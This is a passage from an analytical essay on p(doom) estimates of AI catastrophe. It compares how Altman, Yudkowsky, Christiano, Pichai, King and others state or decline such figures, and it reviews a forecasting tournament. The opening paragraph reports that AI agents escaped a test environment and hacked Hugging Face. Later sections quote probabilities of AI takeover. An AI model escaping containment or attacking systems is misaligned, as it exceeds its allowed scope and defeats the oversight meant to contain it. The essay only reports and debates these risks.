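Altman's answers may simply have changed in response to events. He told Axios that AI had "gone better than people thought it was going to go", and someone who worried in 2023 that ChatGPT might already have started a disaster would have good reason to relax as years passed without one. He had reason to worry again in the summer of 2026, when AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He told Shontell that this led to OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy, and that he had thought "we're in a different league now".

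The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Fortune was covering the hack by 22 July, eight days before Altman told TMZ that the odds were "very low", and his complaint about the 25% came out a month after that. If the hack changed his mind about extinction, it did so slowly. Later evidence may have mattered more. Reports emerged that OpenAI's models had turned up on about a dozen other websites, and an unreleased system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, sooner than he had expected. He told Axios that he was calling for caution because of the general pace of progress, not that one incident. He may not have changed his mind at all, since "real risk" and "very low" can both describe a 1% chance.

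His audiences and their questions changed too. Loizos asked for a worst case, Cotton wanted a percentage, Senra's podcast was about building companies, and Shontell spoke to him during a panic. Some of the apparent change would have happened even if his opinion hadn't changed. The best evidence for this is in The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*, which points out that he gave Mike Allen two interviews four days apart, both around the G20 meeting. In the first he warned of sobering models, and in the second he said there had never been a better time to start a company. The reporter was the same and the technology can hardly have changed in four days, so the difference came from the subject they were discussing. Emphasising different things to different people isn't dishonest, but it means a change in his tone is weak evidence of a change in his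 beliefs.

A third reading is that Altman's answers changed for commercial reasons. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, whose leaders give high numbers, and "pragmatic centrists" describes a position between them and the optimists. In April 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric. Altman also announced in the Fortune interview that OpenAI's share offering was postponed, which may have affected what he said there. But commercial motives could explain almost any answer. Reassurance could help sell OpenAI's products and worry could make the company look responsible, so neither tone is evidence for this reading. Internal guidance on wording would be evidence, as would answers that followed the company's business more closely than the news about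 AI.

Altman's tone may also have changed less than the headlines suggest. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a post from April 2026, when industry leaders were facing personal attacks, in which he called fear of AI "justified" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". He was thus expressing worry and criticising alarm in the same post, three months before his "very low" answer. He returned to the criticism after the September panic. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, published by Cheeky Pint on 29 October 2026, he told John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that the field had not done a great job of explaining why the potential downside was worth it, which is close to what he had told Senra in August.

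## Researchers who say one number hides what matters

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis decline to give a p(doom) because, they say, nobody knows enough to work one out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and several other researchers object that the question lumps together how dangerous the technology is and what people will do about it, which they think would be a problem even if everyone knew much more. Some of them are very worried about AI, and they will often say a good deal about the risk when asked about its parts separately.

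### Danger and response in one number

Suppose, for simplicity, that humanity will either build superintelligence this century or halt the attempt. The formula that combines conditional probabilities then becomes

P(doom) = P(build) × P(doom | build) + P(halt) × P(doom | halt)

The conditional probabilities, P(doom | build) and P(doom | halt), describe how dangerous the technology is. P(build) and P(halt), which add up to 1, are forecasts about politics and business.

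Two people can agree completely about the technology and still have very different p(doom) numbers because they disagree about politics. Suppose Ana and Ben both think doom is 90% likely if someone builds superintelligence, and 5% likely after a halt, because weaker AI systems might still cause a catastrophe. Ana thinks a halt is 80% likely, so her p(doom) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. Ben thinks a halt is only 10% likely, so his is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 81.5%. Anyone who heard only the totals would take Ana for a moderate and Ben for an extremist.

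Carla's p(doom) is also about 22%, but for a very different reason. She is nearly sure that somebody will build superintelligence, and thinks it would probably turn out fine.

| | P(doom) if built | P(doom) if halted | Chance of a halt | Overall p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 5% | 80% | 22% |
| Ben | 90% | 5% | 10% | 81.5% |
| Carla | 23% | 5% | 5% | 22% |

Ana and Ben think a halt would lower the risk by 85 percentage points, while Carla thinks it would lower it by 18. If a treaty made a halt somewhat more likely, Ana would therefore have as much reason to support it as Ben, and far more than Carla, even though she and Carla have the same p(doom).

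Some decisions depend on the total probability. A person deciding how much to save for retirement cares whether the catastrophe will happen, and hardly cares which forecast the figure came from. But a legislator voting on a ban needs to know how dangerous building would be and how dangerous halting would be.

### Yudkowsky's objections and his alternative question

Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop exchanging "AI timelines" (guesses about when AGI will arrive) at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they started exchanging p(doom) numbers instead. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his five objections in full.

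His first point is that a useful estimate of doom has to be conditional on what people do, as Ana and Ben's case shows. His second is that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how things work. Ana and Carla disagree about how likely doom is if someone builds superintelligence, but people can also disagree about what doom would be like. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same figure, one of whom expects AI to strip humans for their atoms while the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. Preventing these two outcomes would plausibly take different measures.

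Third, Yudkowsky thinks that forcing a vague intuition into a number may damage the intuition. He describes the numbers as "pretty rough log-odds", meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale the step from 90% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 90%, so a general sense of being in deep trouble could correspond to quite different percentages. Fourth, he thinks most people lack the calibration training needed to express such a number meaningfully. Fifth, he thinks people use p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which puts pressure on them when they should be thinking calmly about the underlying facts and guessing the outcome only at the very end.

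The first two objections are reasons to ask for more probabilities, with clearer conditions, while the third and fourth count against any numerical answer, including a conditional one. One LessWrong user found this part of the argument underdeveloped, because numbers are clear and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Another defended Yudkowsky by comparing a p(doom) to a summary statistic, arguing that it is clear but contains very little information about how the person reached it.

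Yudkowsky has long held this view. In a 2008 essay he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities. A LessWrong user called Orthonormal still blamed him for the fashion for p(doom) numbers, because his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" discussed humanity's survival in terms of log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about fighting for changes in the log-odds, and that he never tried to give an absolute number in it. This distinction fits his first objection, because a change in the odds measures what an action achieves.

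Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to giving a single number but still takes a clear position. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, amounts to saying that P(doom | build) is close to 1. It leaves open whether anyone will build superhuman AI, which he is trying to influence.

Instead of asking for a p(doom), Yudkowsky would have people ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Someone who sees no danger can answer "nothing". One LessWrong user's answer depended on what it would take to build AGI, which a p(doom) of 70% would not have shown. If AGI required many times more computing power than today's best models, this user would want a permanent worldwide halt under a military treaty between China and the United States. If a few simple insights and less than $50 million were enough, the user thought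 there might be no policy that would work.

Other users objected that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means, which could be a United Nations treaty, American regulation or the conduct of a few leading laboratories. They also objected to the word "necessary", since if either of two treaties would be enough, neither is necessary. And they found it unclear how much risk may remain, because no policy could make extinction impossible and cutting the chance to 10% might take much less than cutting it to 0.1%.

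One user thought this last complaint unhelpful, because people can discuss how to fix a door without stating the probability that a new hinge will work. Another replied that the problem is more like asking in 1920 what policy would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Someone else proposed that the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. That target seems sensible, but checking whether a policy meets it requires estimating the probability of doom under that policy.

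*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* also suggests a simpler fix: asking for both the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the chance of doom all things considered. A user objected that the first figure could greatly overstate the danger, because developers will have different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, and that people would keep mistaking it for a forecast. The objection is fair, but it applies to this particular condition, not to conditional questions in general.

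### Christiano's separate odds

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has answered the question in parts more thoroughly than anyone else discussed here. He published "My views on 'doom'" in April 2023 because people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and different versions of that question had different answers. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his full list. In that list, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a takeover means that AI systems seize control from people.

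| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't, but smarter AI that they build does so later | 7% |
| **Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| They die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| They die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
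| AI takeover, as above | 22% |
| Deaths without a takeover, as above | 9% |
| Some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |

The three main outcomes overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. The 11% chance that a takeover kills most people counts towards both the 22% and the 20%. Without the overlaps, Christiano's numbers come to roughly this:

- an 11% chance that AI takes over and most people die
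- an 11% chance that AI takes over and most people survive
- a 9% chance that most people die without a takeover
- a 15% chance that humanity ruins its future in some other way
- a 54% chance that it avoids all of these

The split is approximate because only Christiano's estimate for deaths has a ten-year limit, though he told a reader that almost all of his takeover probability falls within those ten years.

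Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the questioner means by doom, but reference lists usually give only one figure for him. None of the three is exactly the probability of extinction, because by "most humans" he meant more than half.

Totals would also hide a difference between Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin said in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by then made up at least three quarters of his total. In Christiano's list, most people die in fewer than half of the ruined futures. Buterin was much more optimistic overall, but thought that if things did go wrong, humanity would probably go extinct.

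Christiano warned readers not to make too much of the numbers. He said they had "0.5 significant figures", and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He shares some of Altman's and Hassabis's doubts about precision, but he responds by attaching a warning to his numbers rather than withholding them.

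His estimates already allowed for the efforts he expected people to make. When a reader asked about a world without such efforts, he put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50%, compared with 15% overall. This implies he expected human effort to remove 70% of the danger. The conditional question was also vague. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, since even a company that only wanted to sell a good product would take some care.

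In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and also joined its Safety and Security Committee. The "meaningful risk" of losing control that Chivers quoted comes from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026). Axios instead quoted Christiano as saying that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

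Christiano still gave numbers. "Meaningful" summarized an estimate that he gave in full a few paragraphs later, at the end of his statement, where he put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If the first year passes safely, that works out to about 6% in each of the following two, so he apparently expects the danger to grow.

The new 15% isn't directly comparable with the 15% from 2023. The earlier figure was for a takeover by human-built AI, with no date attached, while the later one is for loss of control by September 2029. A 15% chance within three years is much more alarming than the same chance at some unspecified time, so readers can learn more about how his views have shifted from the new deadline than from the unchanged percentage.

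### Pichai's self-correcting risk

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, also distinguishes the danger from the outcome, but unlike Christiano he gives no numbers. When Lex Fridman interviewed him in June 2025, Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10% and asked for Pichai's. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai answered that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic because he had faith in humanity to rise to the occasion. He said that if p(doom) were high, everyone would at some point agree on bringing it down, which he called a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk.

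Pichai declines to give a number, but he answers the question in parts, which is considerably more informative than "non-zero". He is saying that doom would be fairly likely if nobody did anything, that people probably will do something, and that it will probably work.

His argument can sound as though a self-modulating risk has no fixed probability to report. It can have one. Suppose doom would be 50% likely if nobody responded. Suppose also that for each percentage point of risk people perceive, they make enough effort to remove 8% of the danger. If they perceive a 10% risk, they remove 80% of the danger, which leaves a risk of exactly 10%. More generally, if r is the risk with no response, k is the strength of the response and q is the risk that people perceive, their perception is accurate when

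q = r × (1 − k × q), which gives q = r / (1 + k × r)

If r is 0.5 and k is 8, q is 0.1. The real response would be far less tidy, but someone who believes in this mechanism can still estimate where it will settle.

The example also shows a weakness in Pichai's optimism. If reassuring statements led people to perceive a risk of only 2%, their efforts would remove just 16% of the danger and leave a risk of 42%. Pichai is counting on humanity's response, which depends on people believing that the risk is high, so telling them things will work out may weaken it. He did call the underlying risk "pretty high", which helps, but that phrase gives people little idea of how hard they need to work.

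People sometimes respond to a global danger as he expects. In 1987, only two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone. But scientists could measure the hole, it grew over years, and relatively few companies made the chemicals. An AI catastrophe might leave less time. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

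The events of September 2026 were a partial test. According to Axios, Jacob Coxon's resignation post from Anthropic drew over 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing. So people who heard that the risk was high paid attention, and at least one politician acted. It is much less clear whether the attention lowered the risk. Christiano wrote the same week that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

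Fear of AI can also speed up its development. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Still, if every laboratory reasons this way, a higher perceived risk raises P(build), which is the opposite of the feedback Pichai described.

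Pichai told Fridman that the leader of an organisation can achieve almost anything by aligning its incentives, but that it's "very tough to organize all of humanity that way". In 2023, when an interviewer suggested that he could simply email Google's engineers and tell them to take six months off, he questioned what that would achieve if others carried on. He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. His optimism therefore depends on governments cooperating under pressure, and he has given no reason to think they will do so in time.

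### Forecasting one's own behaviour

Pichai helps to decide how fast Google develops AI, so any p(doom) he gave would partly be a prediction about his own decisions. Some LessWrong users object to the question for this reason, because they think it treats people as observers of an outcome they can influence. Similarly, a doctor would rather know whether a smoker intends to quit than hear the smoker's estimate of the chance they will still be smoking next year.

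Such forecasts can also change what they describe. A finance minister who announces a 30% chance of a run on the banks may well cause one. Similarly, when the head of an AI company predicts that rivals will never slow down, the rivals may conclude that this company won't either. A low number can also mislead. Someone might have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to step in before things get dangerous, while the public takes the number to mean that no intervention is needed.

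The usual reply is that hardly anyone has that much influence. Even if an ordinary person devoted their life to preventing a catastrophe, p(doom) would probably change by a tiny fraction of a percentage point, so they can forecast much as a spectator would. This seems right for most people, but much less so for Pichai, Altman or Hassabis, so the objection is strongest for the people whose refusals attract the most criticism. Even so, each of them could answer conditional versions of the question, such as how likely doom would be if their company continued on its present course, and how likely it would be if all the leading companies slowed down together.

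### King on p(doom) as a badge

Isaac King's first complaint in *Stop talking about p(doom)* is that the term is ambiguous. King's many readings of the question have different probabilities, and different facts would settle them. A disagreement about doom in the next ten years may be about whether large language models can lead to AGI at all. Two people who agree on that might still disagree about whether AGI would soon become superintelligent, or how hard superintelligence would be to align. If they only exchange numbers, they won't find out which of these questions they disagree about.

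A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that the ambiguity used to matter less. In the classic scenario, an AI quickly becomes vastly more capable and seizes control, so the chance of doom in the few years after AGI is nearly the same as the chance of doom at any time. People now worry about a much wider variety of dangers, including slow ones, so the two probabilities can differ greatly.

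King also objects to the effect on audiences. Most people, King argues, find explicit probabilities strange, as they do the idea that AI might kill everyone, and someone who meets both together may reject both for good. Campaigners persuaded the public to worry about climate change and nuclear war without leading with probabilities, which they mostly kept for academic work. King would rather tell a general audience that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology" and get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects, such as whether they will come to a party.

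According to King, p(doom) has become a shibboleth within the field, a word that marks its user as a member. People who worry about AI celebrate when a powerful person says it, and some give a high number to show that they belong. Opponents can then treat all "doomers" as a single camp and dismiss them all when one argues badly. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* similarly says that people with high numbers advise ignoring anyone with a low number, and vice versa.

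Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked because he was not particularly confident in his answer. He also thought that when interviewers routinely ask for quick guesses, they make the guesses seem more important than they are. His work suggests that he takes the risk seriously even though he declined to give a number.

King describes the essay as "complete speculation", somewhat informed by arguments on Twitter. One reader doubted its central claim about group membership, saying that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone sets a person apart far more than the term p(doom) does. King replied that people often react to a phrase more than to the idea behind it, and that many who reject the label "effective altruist" are happy to look for effective charities.

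The essay dates from January 2024, and events in September 2026 count partly against it. King had called p(doom) "an extremely ineffective rhetorical tactic", but Axios reports that Coxon's warning became far more explosive once Evan Hubinger backed it and put the chance of extinction above 10%. Millions of people apparently understood that 10% was a lot without having studied probability theory. But many of them also took Hubinger's post for a blunder or a marketing ploy, the sort of suspicion King expected.

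### What a careful questioner can do

Much of the criticism of p(doom) is about badly worded questions, which an interviewer can fix by defining the outcome, setting a date and stating the conditions. For example, they could ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 if the leading companies carry on as they are, and then for the chance if governments enforce a halt. If they also asked how likely a halt is, they could calculate the overall probability.

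Even if the person won't answer the third question, their first two answers limit what their overall p(doom) can be, because it is a weighted average of the two conditional ones and must lie between them. "It depends on what we do" is therefore a better reason to give two numbers than to give none. Ana could decline to predict politics and still tell the interviewer that her p(doom) was between 5% and 90%, and that nearly all of the difference depended on whether there was a halt.

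However, breaking the question up can distort the answer. *In partial defence of p(doom)* warns of the "multiple stage fallacy". People who split a disaster into many steps and multiply the probabilities often get a total that is too low, because they forget that one step tends to make the others more likely. Six independent steps at 70% each give a total of about 12%. But if the first step makes each of the other five 95% likely, the total is about 54%.

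Splitting a disaster into separate kinds can raise people's estimates of its total probability. In a study published in 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. Students who estimated "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%, while those who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. Christiano's 46% is also a sum of separate estimates, and he might have given a lower figure without listing the parts. Asking for both the parts and the total would at least show whether they agree.

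A single rough number is also useful at the start of a conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that the figure is little use to two people who already know the arguments. But if an employee of an AI company answers below 1%, that suggests talking about why anyone worries, while an answer of 80% suggests talking about what the employee should do. "Why?" is a natural follow-up to either. In a debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%, so the audience could see at once that they disagreed about more than the details of regulation.

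The same essay illustrates what such a number leaves out. Its author's p(doom) is around 80%, and most of the other 20% comes from the possibility that the American government will stop everyone in the world from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The 80% is therefore largely a forecast of what the American government will do. The author evidently thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anybody built it soon, but someone who heard only "80%" would not know that.

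When Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high", Fridman could have asked how high, and how much of it Pichai expected people to remove. Instead he brought up the chance that humanity destroys itself without AI, which he thought AI might reduce, and Pichai agreed. It is sensible to consider that chance when deciding whether to build AI, because a halt would leave those other dangers in place. But raising it meant that Pichai never had to put a number on either part of his answer.

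## Is the probability too uncertain to state?

Defining the outcome, deadline and conditions doesn't help if nobody could know the answer. Demis Hassabis has called putting a number on the risk "nonsense" for this reason, and Sam Altman says he doesn't know how anyone could arrive at one. Neither has explained the objection at any length, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they go through the ways a forecaster might justify a p(doom) and conclude that none of them works.

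Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They don't mind people making such forecasts as an academic exercise or using them in private decisions. If somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence before worrying about the number. They think people forget to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI.

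### Where a number could come from

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. This works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car accidents, where an insurer's answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. It is less reliable in politics. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that although a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

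A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, they still don't know whether people could control it.

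A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory to rely on can still appeal to their own record. Narayanan and Kapoor make two objections to this. First, skill doesn't necessarily carry over from one subject to another, so someone who is good at predicting elections has no special authority on alien landings. Second, scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the squared-error rule.

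These figures depend on F and G forecasting different events, so one can be luckier than the other. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Checking G alone is easier still. Someone who gives 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events, none of which happens, is almost certainly exaggerating. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration undetectable. Their point about skill not carrying over is harder to answer, because a forecaster could be excellent at judging 1,000 ordinary unlikely events and still be very bad at judging extinction.

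Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upwards. They acknowledge that there are reasons estimates could be too low, but leave them out because they think those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That doesn't help anyone work out whether the estimates are too high, though it may be a good rule for a legislature.

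### Deutsch on discoveries nobody has made

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a more radical objection in *Against Bayesianism*, a conversation with the podcaster Joe Walker. He argues that the future of civilisation depends on discoveries, which nobody can know before somebody makes them. A forecast of energy production written in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity. Someone who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have predicted no global warming, since the world would have little use for fossil fuels. They would still have been wrong, because they couldn't have known that environmentalists would turn against nuclear energy.

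In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that where new knowledge will significantly affect what happens, no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome". He therefore rejects Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. He accepts calculations about asteroids from the asteroid belt because a good explanation supports them. This reasoning goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies it to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and treats the scenario as prophecy.

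Popper's argument shows that nobody can know the content of a future discovery, but it doesn't show that nobody can be reasonably confident some discovery will come. Pharmaceutical companies know that about one in ten drugs entering human trials wins approval, and they plan around this without knowing which drugs will work. But they have a reference class in past drug trials, so Deutsch's argument is most convincing where no reference class exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument already covers those cases.

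The argument that nobody can predict discoveries also counts equally against confident optimism, since it means nobody can predict that researchers will learn to control superintelligence in time. Deutsch wants knowledge to grow faster, and tells Walker that no civilisation has ever destroyed itself by creating too much scientific knowledge, while many died for lack of it. He generally distrusts inferences from past cases to new ones, but offers this one as what even a Bayesian ought to conclude.

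Harford worries that even a correct number could be useless. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been accurate, but they hadn't thought about whether people would do that computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone who knew that p(doom) was exactly 7% still wouldn't know what to guard against. That is a reason to ask further questions, as Eliezer Yudkowsky also wants people to do, rather than to conclude that the question of p(doom) has no answer.

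### What follows from not knowing

Some people forecast wars and elections well, even though each one is unique in some respect. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has defended giving probabilities to unique events, and that they object to p(doom) estimates only because the evidence about AI extinction is too poor. Refusers who say that a probability requires a frequency are therefore making a stronger claim than the best-known critics of p(doom) do.

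A common reply to refusers is that they rely on a probability whether they state one or not. Suppose that building superintelligence would bring a benefit B if it went well and a loss L if it ended in catastrophe, both compared with not building it. Building it has a positive expected value if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which means p < B / (B + L)

If the loss is nine times as large as the benefit, going ahead is worthwhile only if p is below 10%, so anyone who goes ahead is acting as though it is.

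But an observer can't work backwards from the decision to the number without knowing how the person values the two outcomes. Even then, the decision would give only an upper limit. And if the head of a laboratory believes that rivals will build superintelligence anyway, their decision depends on how much their own participation changes the risk. They could think that doom is 50% likely and that their company makes it slightly less so. Altman's and Hassabis's work therefore doesn't reveal their p(doom), though they need some rough view of the danger to justify that work.

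Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, calls it a fallacy to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. The article responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued in 2023 that nobody had foreseen the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that existential risk from AI was a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and that society should go ahead with AI.

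His test case is an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. He then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and finds three, all of which he rejects:

- Someone might say that there have been about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everybody, so the base rate is about 0%. Alexander answers that on perhaps a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species has arisen and its predecessor has died out, which makes the base rate about 100%.
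- Someone might list a hundred things that could happen, of which extinction is only one, and give it 1%. By that method anyone could make the starship safer by thinking up more things for the aliens to do.
- Someone might treat whatever lacks proof as having no chance of being true. Alexander compares this to early assurances that there was "no evidence" the new coronavirus spread between people.

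Alexander wrongly says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. That figure comes from counting two possibilities, yes and no, and he has just explained why nobody should get probabilities by counting possibilities. If we instead count three possibilities for the future, with AI killing nobody, some people or everybody, the same rule gives extinction 33%. Total ignorance is no better a reason for 50% than for 1%. Alexander's own p(doom) at the time was also 33%, but he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.

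Hassabis goes from "nobody knows" to "we need ten times as much research", so he doesn't commit the fallacy of treating uncertainty about the risk as a reason to think it low. Altman is more open to that criticism, because he told TMZ that the odds were "very low" while doubting that anyone could work them out, and he gave no other reason for thinking them low.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. He added that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor promised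 to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay. Their argument against probability estimates doesn't support that claim, and Englander is right that governments would be betting on a negligible risk if they designed policy only for that case.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the most elaborate attempt to get good estimates, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or superforecasters. Hadshar, in an account written with the organisers, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for persuasive written explanations.

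The organisers couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted each other's answers and earned more for predicting them accurately. The hope is that careful people will converge on the truth, so the best way to predict the others' answers is to look for the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would converge in this way on a subject with so little evidence. They also point out that in any repeat of the tournament, participants could start from the published medians.

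"Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes cases where fewer than 5,000 people survive. The medians for AI were as follows.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
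| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 about eight times higher than the superforecasters did, and estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter 0.25% or less.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. Participants may have felt freer to do this because nobody would ever score their long-range forecasts. Consistent with this explanation, those most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else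 was.

The makeup of the two groups may explain part of the gap. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

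Some of the disagreement turns out to be about dates. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070:

| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the earlier table because only some participants answered these questions. Assuming AGI by 2070 narrows the gap from ninefold to sixfold. Allowing another century narrows it to little more than twofold, because the superforecasters' estimate triples while the experts' hardly changes. These ratios are rough, since only about 23 experts replied and the definitions of extinction differed slightly. Still, they suggest that many superforecasters think advanced AI is dangerous but that the worst harm would take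 a long time to happen. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) likewise reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A p(doom) with a deadline of 2100 understates how worried these people are.

The remaining disagreement matters because no one can tell which group to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and the accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the inaccurate ones. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025,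 and experts 8.6%.

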